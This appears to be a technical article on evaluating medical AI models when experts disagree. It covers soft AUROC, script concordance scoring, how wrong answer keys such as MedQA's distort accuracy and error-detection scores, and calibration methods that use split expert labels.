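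Ordinary AUROC only compares positive images with negative ones. The soft version compares every pair of images and weights each pair by the chance that the higher-scored image is positive and the lower-scored one negative. If a model scores the image that all the experts called positive above the one that six of ten called positive, the pair adds 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 to its total. The reverse order adds 0.6 × 0 = 0. Ordinary AUROC counts both images as positive, so their relative order doesn't affect it.

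Soft scores are usually lower, but this doesn't mean the model is worse. When experts disagree on many images, even the best possible ranking can't reach 1.0, so a soft score can only be compared with other soft scores on the same data.

Lionetti and colleagues compared four image-recognition networks on nine tasks, three involving skin lesions and six involving chest X-rays. The soft metrics changed which network ranked first on several tasks. VGG-16, an old network, came out best on three X-ray tasks. For one of these, detecting a collapsed lung, ordinary and soft AUROC were only loosely related (R² = 0.465). That figure comes from four networks, so a small change in one score could alter it a lot. The skin lesion ratings came from groups of students rather than dermatologists, so some of the disagreement between raters may be due to inexperience.

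More convincing evidence comes from resampling the individual ratings and ranking the methods again across 13 tasks. The rankings from soft metrics varied less than those from ordinary metrics. Changing one vote can flip a majority label, but it changes the share of ten raters who chose that label by only 0.1.

### Script concordance tests

Medical schools have long used exams that allow for disagreement among experts. In a script concordance test, the examinee reads a short case in which several diagnoses or plans are reasonable. Each question names one of these and adds a new finding, such as a laboratory result. The examinee rates from −2 to +2 how strongly the finding counts against or for that diagnosis or plan.

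In a script concordance test, a panel of experienced physicians answers the same questions separately, and their answers become the scoring key. Important exams need about 15 panel members, according to *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008). An answer's credit is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. In the paper's example, 15 members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. An examinee gets 1 point for −2, 2/15 for −1, 1/15 for 0 and nothing for the other two answers.

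Each answer's credit is proportional to its votes from the panel, with the most popular answer always getting a full point. If a panel of 15 splits eight to seven, the two answers get 1 and 0.88 points, whereas using vote shares would give them 0.53 and 0.47.

Fournier and colleagues report that questions that cause some disagreement on the panel are better at separating experienced from inexperienced examinees than questions on which the panel agrees. Very large disagreement only adds noise. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (2009), Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues gave such a test to 155 people. Medical students averaged 51.6%, residents 71.2% and specialists 76.7%. The researchers dropped 20 of the original 90 questions after seeing the results, which may have widened the gaps. The answer key did not use patient outcomes, so the scores show only that specialists think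 more like other specialists than students and residents do.

This kind of scoring can change how AI models rank. PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a test of 750 such questions that McCoy and colleagues built from ten datasets. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, did worse than the simpler GPT-4o on script concordance questions, although it did better on other medical benchmarks. Models often scored below senior residents, and AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes this to overconfidence.

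These models are old, so their scores don't show how well current ones would do. The models may also have lost some points because of how they used the scale. If nine panel members choose +1, four choose +2 and two choose 0, a model that answers +2 gets 4/9, or 0.44, even though it agrees with most of the panel that the finding supports the diagnosis.

### One right answer or a range of opinion?

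Some researchers hold that most medical questions have a right answer, and that disagreement shows how far experts are from finding it. Dawid and Skene's model assumes one true label for each item. STABLEVAL does too, even though it gives partial credit, because the credit is the probability that a single hidden label is right. Suppose 100 physicians, each right 80% of the time on other questions, split 55 to 45 on this one. Dawid and Skene's model gives odds of about a million to one (4¹⁰) that the majority is right, because it treats the other 45 answers as mistakes. That is reasonable for a dose calculation, but not for a choice between two acceptable treatments.

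Others argue that a model should predict the range of expert opinion itself. Gitau argues that a label is correct if it fits a professional standard, and that such standards are open to interpretation and change over time. He proposes labels that record the share of experts who chose each category, or at least publishing a measure of their agreement. *The problem with the 'truth'* makes a similar case for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Scans, surgery and tissue samples often point to different conclusions, so a label could give the likelihood of disease instead of forcing a "yes" or "no".

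The evidence on why experts disagree supports both sides. Two dermatologists who discussed some of the least certain cases with Stutz and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. But the MedQA physicians agreed much more often after seeing the answer key, so gaps in these generalists' knowledge probably caused at least some of their earlier disagreement, and a model that reproduced their first answers would copy those gaps.

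Making the question precise resolves part of the dispute. The growth in the photograph is either a melanoma or it isn't, and a biopsy could settle it, but the photograph alone can support only a probability. The share of experts who vote for melanoma may not match that probability. If six dermatologists each think there is a 30% chance of melanoma and a 70% chance of haemangioma, all six will name haemangioma, and melanoma's share of the vote will be zero. Asking each expert for a probability or a ranked list avoids this problem.

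For other questions, no test could resolve the experts' disagreement, because it is about where a category begins or how much risk is worth taking.

| Question | Likely reason for a split | Suitable reference |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation with all the values given | A slip or a misread rule | The recomputed answer |
| What a named version of a guideline recommends | Outdated knowledge | The text of the guideline |
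| A diagnosis from a photograph | Too little information | A biopsy result for the diagnosis, a probability for the confidence |
| Whether a borderline cell is abnormal | No sharp boundary | The share of experts in each category |
| A choice between two reasonable treatments | Different attitudes to risk | A list of acceptable answers, or the share of experts choosing each |

For the first two, rechecking the source helps more than adding votes. For the last two, a single label would mark a defensible answer wrong. But measuring a range of opinion takes many raters. If 15 physicians are about evenly divided, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 10 points would take nearly 100 physicians. Most medical benchmarks don't have the budget for that, so a list of acceptable answers is often more realistic than an exact percentage.

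Whichever view a benchmark maker takes, publishing the individual ratings lets others try a different method later, because the votes can't be recovered from a majority label. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 318 cases that three dermatologists had each judged clear enough to assess, with the aim of comparing AI models with individual dermatologists. The public labels didn't clearly show which dermatologist had made which diagnosis, so the researchers had to reconstruct this and could use only 78 of the cases. The dermatologists were less confident in those 78 cases, and their consensus was weaker, than in the 240 left out.

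## What do bad labels do to accuracy scores and to tests of error detection?

Wrong answer keys lower a good model's accuracy score by about the share of keys that are wrong, so having 3% of keys wrong lowers the score by about three points. They do far more damage to tests of error detection, because a strong model makes few real mistakes, and right answers marked wrong because of bad keys can easily outnumber them.

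### A thousand questions and thirty wrong keys

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions and answers 970 correctly. The answer key is wrong on 30 of the questions, about the rate Google's physicians found in MedQA. The model is as accurate on those 30 as on the rest, so it answers 29 correctly, but all 29 are marked wrong. Its one mistake differs from the faulty key, so it is marked wrong too.

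| | Marked right | Marked wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 941 | 29 | 970 |
| Truly wrong | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 941 | 59 | 1,000 |

The measured accuracy is 94.1% instead of 97.0%. The measured error rate is 5.9%, almost double the true one.

Now suppose a researcher uses these labels to test a perfect confidence estimator, which gives every truly right answer a higher score than every truly wrong one. Its true AUROC is 1.0. To measure it, the researcher compares answers marked right with answers marked wrong. In 30 of 59 cases the answer marked wrong really is wrong, and the estimator ranks it lower. In the other 29 cases both answers are right, so the estimator has no reason to rank either one higher, and the pair comes out in the expected order about half the time:

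observed AUROC = (30 ÷ 59) × 1 + (29 ÷ 59) × 0.5 ≈ 0.75

A perfect estimator therefore looks mediocre.

Wrong keys can also rank a worse model above a better one. On this test, a model that always gives the true answer scores 97%, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong keys. Suppose a second model has memorised the 30 wrong keys and is right on 950 of the other 970 questions. Its true accuracy is 95%, but it scores 98%, compared with the better model's 94.1%.

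### A formula for the observed AUROC

The same reasoning works for any estimator. Let A be its true AUROC, a the share of answers marked right that are wrong, and b the share of answers marked wrong that are right. A pair of answers, one marked right and one marked wrong, falls into one of four cases:

| Answer marked right is truly | Answer marked wrong is truly | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer marked right has the higher score |
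|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Right | Right | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| Wrong | Right | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns, adding the rows and collecting terms gives:

observed AUROC = 1/2 + (A − 1/2)(1 − a − b)

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) derive the same four terms in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. The label errors shrink the AUROC's distance from 0.5. In the example, a is 0 and b is 29 ÷ 59, or 0.49, so about half of that distance remains. Two estimators with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 would have measured AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.65. With 59 answers marked wrong, the standard error of each measured AUROC is about 0.04, so the true difference of 0.10 becomes hard to detect.

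The formula assumes that label errors are independent of the confidence scores, given whether an answer is actually right. In the example, the 29 right answers marked wrong would have the same distribution of scores as the other 941 right answers.

A simpler version appears in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* by Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025). If each label flips at random with probability p, they find:

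observed AUROC = (1 − 2p) × A + p

This is the general formula with a and b both equal to p, which holds when half of the answers are truly right. With 3% of labels flipped at random, it gives 0.97 for a perfect estimator. But when 97% of the answers are right, the same flip rate labels about 29 right answers in every 1,000 as wrong and only about one wrong answer as right. Then b is about 0.5, a is almost zero, and the perfect estimator scores 0.75. Applying the balanced formula to a model this accurate would therefore underestimate the loss, giving 0.03 instead of 0.25.

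Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, reach the same result as Ielanskyi and colleagues by another route. They show that e random errors among N labels, in balanced data, shift the AUROC by an average of:

(e ÷ N) × |2A − 1|

Wrong labels lower the score of a perfect estimator the most and don't lower the score of one that guesses. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect estimator would score 0.90. Amit and colleagues avoid the problem by testing models on generated tasks, such as multiplying matrices, for which a program can compute the one right answer, but this is rarely possible for clinical questions.

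### The same error rate hurts better models more

Suppose the share of questions with wrong keys stays at 3% while models improve. For simplicity, assume again that a model is as accurate on those questions as on the rest, and that its mistakes never match a wrong key.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Answers marked wrong | Of these, truly right | Observed AUROC of a perfect estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
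| 70% | 67.9% | 321 | 21 (7%) | 0.97 |
| 90% | 87.3% | 127 | 27 (21%) | 0.89 |
| 97% | 94.1% | 59 | 29 (49%) | 0.75 |
| 99% | 96.0% | 40 | 30 (75%) | 0.63 |

As a model's accuracy rises from 70% to 99%, the loss in measured accuracy from wrong answer keys grows only from about two points to three. The AUROC falls much faster because the model makes fewer real mistakes, while right answers are still marked wrong. A researcher could ignore the wrong keys at 70% accuracy, but at 99% three of every four "mistakes" in the test are right answers.

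This makes it risky to compare estimators across models. Suppose one model is 90% accurate and its estimator has a true AUROC of 0.80, while another is 97% accurate and its estimator has a true AUROC of 0.90. The measured AUROC would be 0.74 for the first estimator and 0.70 for the second, so the better estimator would look worse.

Freyer and colleagues report AUROCs against the original MedQA keys for decision models whose accuracy ranges from 67.71% to 89.08%. If 2.9% of those keys are wrong and the models answer the affected questions as well as the rest, a perfect estimator would score an AUROC of about 0.97 on the weakest model and 0.88 on the strongest. Errors in the keys could therefore explain part of any difference in AUROC between those models.

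### MedQA's top scores and its faulty questions

The best generative model in Freyer and colleagues' tests, from October 2026, scored 96.86% on MedQA, missing 40 of the 1,273 questions. Physicians who relabelled the same test for Saab and colleagues flagged an average of 7.4%, or about 94 questions, for missing information, a wrong answer key or ambiguity. Even if all 40 misses were flagged questions, the model matched the key on at least 54 others that the physicians considered unfit for scoring.

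About 37 of the flagged questions probably had a wrong answer key. If the best model answered all of them correctly, only three of its 40 "mistakes" would be real, and a perfect confidence estimator would score 0.54, barely better than guessing. If the model instead agreed with 18 of the wrong keys, 21 of the 40 would be real mistakes and the perfect estimator would score about 0.76, though the model's accuracy score is 96.86% in both cases.

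Results for Google's Med-Gemini suggest that models often give the same answer as a wrong key. Its accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 91.8% when Saab and colleagues left out the 94 flagged questions. These figures imply that it missed about 16 of the 94, roughly twice the rate on the other questions. Even if all 16 were among the 37 with wrong keys, its answers still matched about 21 keys that the physicians rejected. Perhaps the physicians were mistaken about some of these. Med-Gemini may also have learned the exam writers' habits, because Google trained it on other MedQA questions. Either way, a real model probably does not get 29 of 30 such questions "wrong", so the example of 1,000 questions is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

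Models may also have memorized test questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options from three exam-style benchmarks and asked them to reconstruct the question. The two best models succeeded about a quarter of the time. Across twelve models, accuracy was on average 7.4 points higher on questions that a model could reconstruct. Nananukul and Kejriwal caution that a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, and that easier questions may be easier to reconstruct. But a model that saw a question in training may also have seen the answer key, and could repeat a wrong answer from it.

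Vals AI's *MedQA* page, last updated in April 2026, lists the benchmark as archived because scores have saturated. The top three models scored 96.52%, 96.38% and 96.37%. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, ranked first, ahead of the company's newer GPT 5.4 at 96.09%. One would expect this if most of the remaining misses came from faulty questions, but differences this small could also be chance. Vals AI used a random sample of 2,000 questions and also tested versions with racial stereotypes inserted, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those on the 1,273-question test.

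The confidence intervals that researchers publish account for chance in which questions are on the test, but they are calculated as if every answer key were right. Nananukul and Kejriwal's best MedQA score was 94.66%, with an interval of 93.3% to 95.8%. On every benchmark, the intervals of their four leading models overlapped. If 2.9% of the MedQA keys are wrong and the best model loses a point on each, its true accuracy is about 97.5%, well outside the interval.

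### When label errors depend on the answer

So far, the 29 right answers marked wrong have had typical confidence scores. With the same number of wrong keys, the observed AUROC can change depending on which right answers are marked wrong. If they are the model's 29 most confident answers, the perfect estimator ranks them above all the answers marked right, and its observed AUROC falls to 30 ÷ 59, or 0.51. If they are its 29 least confident right answers, the observed AUROC is 1.0.

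Amit and colleagues calculated a worst case for balanced data, in which a right answer that scores higher than every wrong one is mislabelled as wrong. All its correctly ranked pairs are then lost, so each error can shift the AUROC by up to 2 ÷ N, where N is the number of answers, however good or bad the estimator is. For 29 errors among 1,000 answers, the limit would be 0.058. The loss in the unbalanced example is 0.49, because each mislabelled answer joins a group of 59 instead of about 500 and so has far more weight.

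Wrong answer keys can make a confidence estimator look worse or better than it is, probably depending on why the keys are wrong. Many of the wrong keys in MMLU's Virology questions were copying errors on easy questions. A model would answer those questions correctly and with high confidence but be marked wrong, so even a good estimator would look bad. When a key is wrong because the evidence is disputed, the model is more likely to have low confidence, which would make the estimator look better than it is.

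Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test against a reference test that also makes mistakes. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this imperfect gold standard bias and notes that a new test can look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two tests err on the same patients. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test detects only half of infected patients but never gives a false alarm, while the new test detects 80% of infected patients. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test still appears to detect 80%, but it appears to give too many false alarms because its correct detections of patients the reference missed are counted as errors. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients (with a correlation of 0.4), the new test appears to detect 96%.

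These errors matter most when they affect one method more than another. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, a faulty reference strongly distorted the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other test's were not.

Santilli and colleagues prove a similar result for confidence estimators. If label errors are independent of the scores, and a and b add up to less than 1, the expected ranking of the estimators stays the same. This is because, under the formula, the AUROC of every estimator tested on the same answers shrinks toward 0.5 by the same factor. But if the errors correlate with one estimator's scores, that estimator gains or loses relative to the others, and the ranking can change. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from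 Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper with a related result for training, that optimising AUROC on corrupted labels leads to the same solution as optimising it on clean ones.

### Short answers and flattering labels

Santilli and colleagues found such a correlation in answer length. They tested eight confidence estimators on general-knowledge questions, using four small models and four datasets. They labelled the same answers with seven correctness functions, automatic methods for deciding whether a free-text answer matches the reference. The ranking of the estimators changed depending on which function they used.

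Suppose the reference answer is "vancomycin" and a model replies, "The most suitable drug for this patient is vancomycin." ROUGE-L F1, a common correctness function, combines the share of the reference that appears in the answer (all of it) with the share of the answer that appears in the reference (one word of nine), which gives a score of 0.2. Many studies require 0.5, so they would count this right answer as wrong, while the single word "vancomycin" would score 1.

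Some estimators also give short answers higher confidence. A simple one multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each word. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a one-word answer gets a confidence of 0.9 and a nine-word answer gets 0.39. The estimator and the label both score the longer answer lower, and this agreement looks like skill at detecting errors. Santilli and colleagues tried length alone as an estimator. It was competitive with the other estimators under correctness functions based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model judged the answers.

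They recommend LLM judges because these agreed best with human raters on a sample of 450 answers. But the raters were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge. High agreement therefore shows that the judges read the answers well, but not whether the reference is right. Both the raters and the judges would fail a medical answer that contradicted a wrong reference, even if the answer was correct.

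*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses 900 human-labelled answers to test this distinction between matching a reference and being factually correct. When automatic labels came close to requiring a strict match with the reference, their errors were mostly correct answers labelled as hallucinations. This is the pattern in the example of 1,000 questions, where a is zero and b is large.

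Ielanskyi and colleagues show how much the choice of correctness function can improve a method's ranking. They ranked 14 confidence estimators first by using the average of several LLM judges, and then by using the correctness function that most favoured each one. An estimator based on the least probable word in the answer was in the top three 12.5% of the time under the judges and 50% under its most favourable function. Some of these differences arose because standard software versions of two overlap measures give a score of zero when the reference is too short (under four words for BLEU and under two for ROUGE-2), so a one-word diagnosis could never count as right.

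Their remedy is to average the AUROCs from several judges. The standard deviation of the AUROC reached about 0.04 with one judge, and using four roughly halved it. Averaging reduces the judges' own errors but not errors in the reference answer they all see. Disagreement among judges can help find reference errors, though. One of the 15 TriviaQA questions on which the judges disagreed most asked what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and its reference answer was "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged copy of "wild cat".

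LLM judges cause a different problem when the tool under test is also a language model. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares tools that check whether a supplied document supports an answer, using test material that includes some medical documents. It measures each tool's accuracy against human labels, language-model labels (which were right only 74.9% of the time), and human labels with 15% flipped at random.

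| Tool | Human labels | Labels from a language model | 15% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check across repeated answers | 75.7% | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| LLM judge given examples | 73.8% | 93.0% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuned small model | 72.7% | 68.5% | 60.5% |
| LLM judge with an optimised prompt | 71.8% | 91.3% | 64.8% |

With labels from a language model, both LLM judges appeared to gain about 19 points and moved ahead of the consistency check. The judges used variants of the kind of prompt that had produced the labels, so mistakes they shared with the labels were scored as correct.

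The random flips also changed the order. Independent errors preserve the order of AUROC scores, which, unlike accuracy, don't depend on where a tool draws the line between "supported" and "unsupported". Random flips of 15% should lower an accuracy of 75.7% to about 68%, but the consistency check's accuracy fell to 57.8%. The researchers had set the cut-off for this tool and the fine-tuned model by maximising F1, and the flipped labels probably led to a worse cut-off.

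### Credit for spotting a bad question

Med-Gemini may show a similar correlation on medical questions. It generates several lines of reasoning for each question, and its uncertainty score is based on entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. Saab and colleagues report that this score tended to be higher on the questions their physicians had flagged (p = 0.033), but they don't say how large the difference was.

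A tendency like this can raise an estimator's AUROC even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose an estimator gives low confidence to all 30 questions with wrong keys and the same high confidence to everything else. It has in effect learned to recognise odd questions. Of the 59 answers marked wrong, 30 belong to those questions and rank below every answer marked right. The other 29 are real mistakes, which tie with the answers marked right and so count as half:

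observed AUROC = (30 ÷ 59) × 1 + (29 ÷ 59) × 0.5 ≈ 0.75

This estimator gets the same score as the perfect one, but its AUROC against the true labels is 0.50. It gives high confidence to 29 of the model's 30 real mistakes and low confidence to 29 right answers. A clinic that used it to choose which answers to check would review mostly right answers and miss nearly all the mistakes.

A model is sometimes right to have low confidence on a flagged question. About half of the flagged MedQA questions lacked information, such as a photograph or a laboratory result, and a model should be unsure when it has to guess what an image shows or when two options are equally defensible. It gets undeserved credit for doubt mainly when the key is wrong and its answer is right. Saab and colleagues give one result for all the flagged questions together, so it isn't clear how much of Med-Gemini's extra uncertainty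 came from such cases. To find out, a researcher could split the 37 or so questions with wrong keys by whether the physicians accepted Med-Gemini's answer, then compare its uncertainty on each group with its uncertainty on sound questions that it answered correctly.

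## What does calibration mean when experts are split?

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, but when experts disagree, "right" can mean that the answer is true, that it matches the answer key, or that a physician picked at random would endorse it. A model calibrated to one of these targets can be badly miscalibrated to another.

Suppose a model is given 100 similar photographs of skin growths, each either a haemangioma or a melanoma, and answers "haemangioma" every time with 70% confidence. Biopsies show that 55 of the growths are haemangiomas. For each photograph, 60% of dermatologists would say haemangioma. The answer key records the majority vote of a new panel of nine dermatologists for each photograph, and lists haemangioma for 73 of the photographs.

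| Target | Rate for "haemangioma" | The model's 70% confidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (biopsy) | 55% | 15 points too high |
| Share of dermatologists | 60% | 10 points too high |
| Answer key | 73% | 3 points too low |

A researcher who had only the answer key would call this model well calibrated, even though it puts the chance of melanoma at 30% when the real chance is 45%.

### How majority votes hide a split

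The key lists haemangioma for 73 photographs because majority voting favours the more popular answer. If 60% of physicians favour answer A, a random panel of three picks A with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, or 65%. A panel of nine picks A 73% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so 98% of the time. A larger panel gives a more stable label but shows less of the disagreement. A model fitted to the majority answers of nine-member panels learns a confidence of 73%, which is 13 points above the share of physicians who favour A.

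Suppose 60% of physicians choose treatment A, 40% choose B, and a model answers A with 73% confidence. Whether 73% is too high depends on what the confidence is supposed to measure. If both treatments are acceptable, and confidence should match the share of physicians who choose A, 73% is too high. But if A is the only right answer to every such question, and 40% of physicians get it wrong, a model that answers A is always right, so 73% is too low.

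### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct a model's confidence after training. The model gives each option a raw score, and a single number T, the temperature, controls how the scores become probabilities:

probability of an option = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all options

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a lower one spreads them apart. The option with the highest score stays the same, so the model's accuracy doesn't change. With scores of 2 for A and 0 for B, the probability of A is 88% at T = 1, 73% at T = 2 and 98% at T = 0.5.

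A researcher chooses the T that gives the highest probability to the labelled answers in a set of questions, by minimising the average of −log(probability of the labelled answer). The result depends on who supplied the labels. Suppose every question in the set has scores of 2 and 0, and 60% of physicians favour A.

| Source of each label | Labels that say A | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 60% | 4.9 |
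| Majority of three | 65% | 3.3 |
| Majority of nine | 73% | 2.0 |
| Majority of 101 | 98% | 0.5 |

The fitted confidence always equals the share of labels that are A. With the same questions and the same physician opinions, labels from single physicians lower the model's confidence from 88% to 60%, while majority votes of 101 physicians raise it to 98%.

### Fitting confidence to the range of opinion

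Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. Their "true label" is drawn at random from the experts' opinions, so "true-label calibration" means that confidence matches the share of experts who agree with the answer. It does not involve outside evidence such as a biopsy.

One theorem concerns a group of cases in which the vote always picks the most popular answer, although only a share q of experts favours it. It assumes that the model's confidence in that answer is already above q. Fitting the temperature to votes pushes this confidence towards 100%, which favours a lower temperature. Fitting it to the experts' shares pushes the confidence towards q, which favours a higher one. The temperature fitted to votes is therefore always lower. For one network that classifies small photographs, it was 2.03 with votes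 and 3.18 with shares.

Tao and colleagues also argue that the error on a single case grows as experts disagree more. They assume that the model is about equally confident on clear and contested cases, and that the leading answer loses support as disagreement grows. Their proof also treats the model's confidence as close to 100%, and the claim can fail when confidence is lower. At a fixed confidence of 90%, for example, the error falls from 10 points when experts are unanimous to zero when 90% of them agree, then rises to 30 points when 60% agree. In the three combinations of dataset and network that they plotted, the measured error did rise steadily with disagreement.

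An artificial dataset shows how a researcher could miss the problem. It has two clear groups of cases and a third on which experts split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error measured against votes from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error measured against how the experts split rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

The remedy is to fit the temperature to the shares, so that A counts as 0.6 of a label and B as 0.4. This doesn't require a full panel for every case. Tao and colleagues also tried using one randomly chosen expert's label per case, and the calibration error stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the result with full shares in all eight tests. Single labels work because, on average, 60% of them are A in cases with this split, so a large set of them preserves the split that a vote removes. For this purpose, a benchmark maker with a budget for 900 ratings may do better to have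 900 questions rated once than 100 questions rated by nine physicians each and decided by vote, but single ratings can't show which questions are contested.

If a dataset has only the voted answers, Tao and colleagues estimate the disagreement from the model's uncertainty. When the model gives the voted answers an average probability of 80%, they spread the other 20% of each label evenly over all the options. This is somewhat circular, because an overconfident model's probabilities show little uncertainty. They also tested Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible correction that adjusts each option's score using the scores of all the others.

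The table gives the calibration error against the experts' shares for two sets of skin images, with two networks tested on each.

| Method | Fitted to | ISIC 2019 | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 25.9%, 21.3% | 34.6%, 37.6% |
| Temperature scaling | Votes | 18.7%, 17.0% | 22.3%, 24.7% |
| Temperature scaling | Votes, softened by the model's doubt | 9.3%, 15.5% | 5.1%, 7.4% |
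| Temperature scaling | One random label per image | 10.1%, 7.5% | 5.1%, 3.3% |
| Dirichlet calibration | Experts' shares | 8.4%, 6.3% | 3.9%, 3.2% |

Dirichlet calibration is more flexible than ordinary temperature scaling, but flexibility alone did not help. When Tao and colleagues fitted Dirichlet calibration to votes, it did worse than temperature scaling in seven of the eight tests.

The dermatologists' labels in these two datasets are simulated. For ISIC 2019, a program generated nine labels per image from a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions, with an average agreement of 75%. Every image with the same consensus diagnosis has the same chance of confusion, so a textbook melanoma is as likely to be contested as a borderline one. The results therefore don't show that the methods can handle real differences between images. Tao and colleagues had real human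 labels only for everyday photographs and pairs of sentences. On those, Dirichlet calibration with shares reduced the error by 71–84% compared with temperature scaling on votes. They did not test a chatbot on medical questions.

### Recovering the truth from unreliable raters

In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) treat disagreement as error. They assume that each item has one true label, "yes" or "no", and try to calibrate the model to that label using only labels from fallible raters.

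Let a be the chance that a physician accepts a wrong answer, b the chance that she accepts a right one, and m the share of answers at some confidence level that are truly right. She then accepts this share of them:

a + (b − a) × m

Suppose a physician accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model's 90% answers are right 90% of the time. She accepts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% of them, so a perfectly calibrated model looks 17 points overconfident. Recalibrating the model to her labels would lower its confidence to 73% and make it underconfident. Rating more answers or averaging the labels of many physicians with the same error rates doesn't help, because the average is still 73%. A majority vote of three such physicians with independent errors gives 81%, which is closer to 90% but still too low.

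If a and b are known, the bias can be removed by replacing each label (1 for "accepted", 0 for "rejected") with a corrected one:

corrected label = (label − a) ÷ (b − a)

An accepted answer then counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. These values make no sense for a single answer, but the average over all answers is (0.73 − 0.1) ÷ 0.7 = 0.90, the true rate. With three or more raters, Hanada and Futami estimate a and b using Dawid and Skene's model. With two raters, they compare how the raters' labels differ between low-confidence and high-confidence items.

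Tests of the label-correction method used four datasets about matters such as income and credit, with two to four simulated raters. One way to recalibrate is to sort items into bins by confidence and replace each bin's confidence with the average label in it. On the income data, this raised the calibration error from 6.6% to 9.2% with uncorrected labels but reduced it to 0.8% with corrected ones. Temperature scaling increased the error on all four datasets with uncorrected labels, and still increased it on one of them with corrected labels.

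Hanada and Futami found the same thing with real raters, using photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by three people. Recalibrating to the average of those labels reduced the error measured against the raters from 2.8% to 0.5% but increased the error measured against the reference labels.

The method needs strong assumptions. Each rater must be as likely to misjudge a right answer that the model gave with 55% confidence as one it gave with 95%, and likewise for wrong answers. This may not hold in medicine, where questions that are hard for the model are often hard for physicians too. The raters' errors must also be independent, as in Dawid and Skene's model. And if physicians can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, b − a is small, and dividing by it greatly magnifies chance variation.

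### Which target to choose

The two methods can produce different confidence levels from the same labels. If physicians accept 73% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence, Tao and colleagues' method would lower the confidence to 73%, while Hanada and Futami's might leave it at 90%. The labels alone aren't enough to determine which is right, because they are the same whether the physicians who objected were mistaken or held a defensible opinion.

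For a dose calculation or a diagnosis that a biopsy can confirm, confidence should match how often the answers are correct, because a clinician deciding whether to check an answer needs to know the chance that it is wrong. Even a small set of biopsy results would help test any correction based on physicians' votes.

For a choice between two reasonable treatments, the share of physicians who favour each one is more informative, because it shows how likely a second opinion is to differ. But it is a poor guide to safety, because most physicians may still favour a treatment that new evidence has discredited. Calibration to the answer key is appropriate for predicting a model's exam score, but it can stand in for calibration to the truth only if the key is nearly always right.

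### Prediction sets

Some systems return a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a confidence score. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the labelled answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

Testoni and Calixto applied it to exam questions in six common specialties. For each calibration question, they collected 20 responses and calculated the share that did not give the keyed answer. If 17 of 20 gave it, the score was 0.15. They set the cutoff at the value that 90% of these scores did not exceed, which was 0.65 for Llama-3.1-70B. For a new question, the set contains every option with a score of 0.65 or less, which is every option given in at least seven of the 20 responses.

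| Model | Sets containing the keyed answer | Average options per set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 |

The 90% guarantee holds on average, and only if the new questions resemble the calibration questions, which may be why Llama fell short. It also applies only to the keyed answer. If 3% of the keys are wrong, and the sets for those questions include the true answer but not the keyed one, sets that contain the key 90% of the time contain the truth about 93% of the time and are slightly larger than necessary.

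Split opinions have the opposite effect and make the sets too small. If 60% of physicians favour A and the calibration labels come from very large panels, the label is almost always A. The set {A} then contains the label nearly every time but leaves out the opinion of 40% of physicians. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) found this effect in dermatologists' diagnoses in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*. They used voted diagnoses to build sets with a target of 72%, and the sets fell short by about 10% on average when measured against the dermatologists' full range of opinion.

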